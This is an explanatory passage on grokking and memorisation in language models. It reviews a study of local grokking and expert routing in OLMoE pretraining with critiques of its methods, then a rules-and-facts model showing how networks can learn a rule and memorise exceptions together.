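Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in an ordinary pretraining run. They analysed ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its training text about once. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers compared training texts with benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

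They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each saved copy of the model to follow instructions and tested it on the benchmarks. Texts were memorised at different times, and benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after many of them had been memorised. In mathematics and code, this rise began after more texts had been memorised than in the other two areas.

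The researchers then paired groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the matching texts levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss levelled off later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because each group has its own timing.

To see what was changing inside the model, they recorded which experts processed each text at every layer. They measured the distance between two texts' routes by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. After the loss levelled off, the routes of different texts became more alike, especially in the early layers, but diverged in the last layer. Benchmark accuracy was higher when routes were more similar, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 between accuracy and route distance. But each correlation uses at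 most ten saved copies of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

This definition of memorisation is much looser than the one in the addition experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it. Unless the model has seen a duplicate, a low loss on a text it hasn't trained on is a form of generalisation.

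The benchmarks also test a different skill from the one measured by the training loss. A model may predict the next word on a page of mathematics well before it can solve the problems there. Benchmark scores can therefore improve later than the training loss without the model switching from memorisation to a general rule.

The jumps in accuracy come partly from how the researchers sorted the questions. They grouped them by the point in training after which the model always answered correctly. For example, one group contains the questions that the model got right from the sixth saved copy onwards. The model must have got all of these wrong at the fifth copy, or they would be in an earlier group. Accuracy in this group therefore jumps from 0% to 100% between the two copies, even if the model learns questions at a steady pace overall. The sorting doesn't explain the delay before the jump.

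The study gives good evidence that a model's internal processing keeps changing after its loss on a text has settled. It can't show that weight decay causes the change, because all ten copies come from one run and the study tracks routes instead of the parameter norm. It also doesn't measure whether the model has stopped using stored answers, since texts could come to share experts while the model still has each one memorised.

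### Could a smooth loss curve hide many small transitions?

Neel Nanda, the lead author of the modular-addition study, has conjectured that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small, abrupt transitions. If a model formed a thousand circuits at different times, and each suddenly lowered the average loss by 0.001, the loss would fall by 1 in total, but no single drop would be visible. In the pretraining experiments of Liu and colleagues, changing only the random seed altered the loss by more than ten times the size of one such drop.

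A smooth loss curve would fit equally well with a thousand circuits that each improve gradually, so the loss alone can't test the conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to group examples in advance by the skill each one needs, then measure the model's performance on each group at closely spaced points in training. Li and colleagues' groups don't meet this condition, because they depend on when the model succeeded.

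Abrupt transitions alone would not show that general circuits were replacing memorised answers. In Nguyen and Reddy's networks, copying appeared suddenly before the network had memorised much of its training set, so there was little to replace. To detect replacement, researchers would have to identify the general circuit, which is difficult in a language model, and measure something like the restricted and excluded losses that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. Repeating the run with several strengths of weight decay would show whether stronger decay makes replacement happen earlier.

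### Rules with exceptions

Some memorised answers have no general replacement. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when a model can learn both a rule and its exceptions.

In their model, each input is a list of random numbers and each label is +1 or −1. Most labels follow a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The remaining fraction, ε, are random, and these are the facts to be memorised. A successful learner applies the rule to new inputs and also recalls the random labels it saw in training. The training problem is the same as learning from partly wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues counted forgetting wrong labels as a success, but here forgetting the random labels is an error.

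A simple linear model can't do both well at any strength of weight penalty. Kernel methods, with their fixed features, have more room. Farné and colleagues show that, for inputs with very many dimensions, two numbers describe such a method: a measures the part that can learn the rule, and b the part that can store individual facts. With squared-error loss, the penalty that gives the best performance on the rule is

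λ = a²·( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ) − b²,

or zero if this is negative. With 10% facts, the expression in brackets is 0.94. Let a = 1. If b² is 0.5, the best penalty is 0.44, and the model loses some of the facts. If b² is 0.94, the best penalty is zero, and the model recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any of these methods can. If b² is larger still, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. Whether a weight penalty improves the rule therefore depends on the features available to the model.

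Trained networks can learn features that let them generalise and memorise at the same time. Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers without weight decay to tell cats from dogs, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. They then froze each network's features and refitted only the output layer with a range of penalties. With features from a four-layer network, the output layer that was most accurate on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. With features from a two-layer network, the most accurate output layer failed to reproduce some of the cars' labels, and with random features it failed on many more.

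The theory describes the end of training, so it doesn't predict whether a network would memorise everything before learning the rule. But it does show that a network can generalise well while keeping what it has memorised. Barron and White didn't find this when they trained their models on arithmetic and 50 capital cities together. The two largest models learned all the capitals and all the training expressions, but no model got the held-out expressions right.

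Weight decay shrinks the weights that store true exceptions as well as those that store mistaken labels, so it can erase a fact that appears only once or twice in the training text and cannot be derived from a rule.
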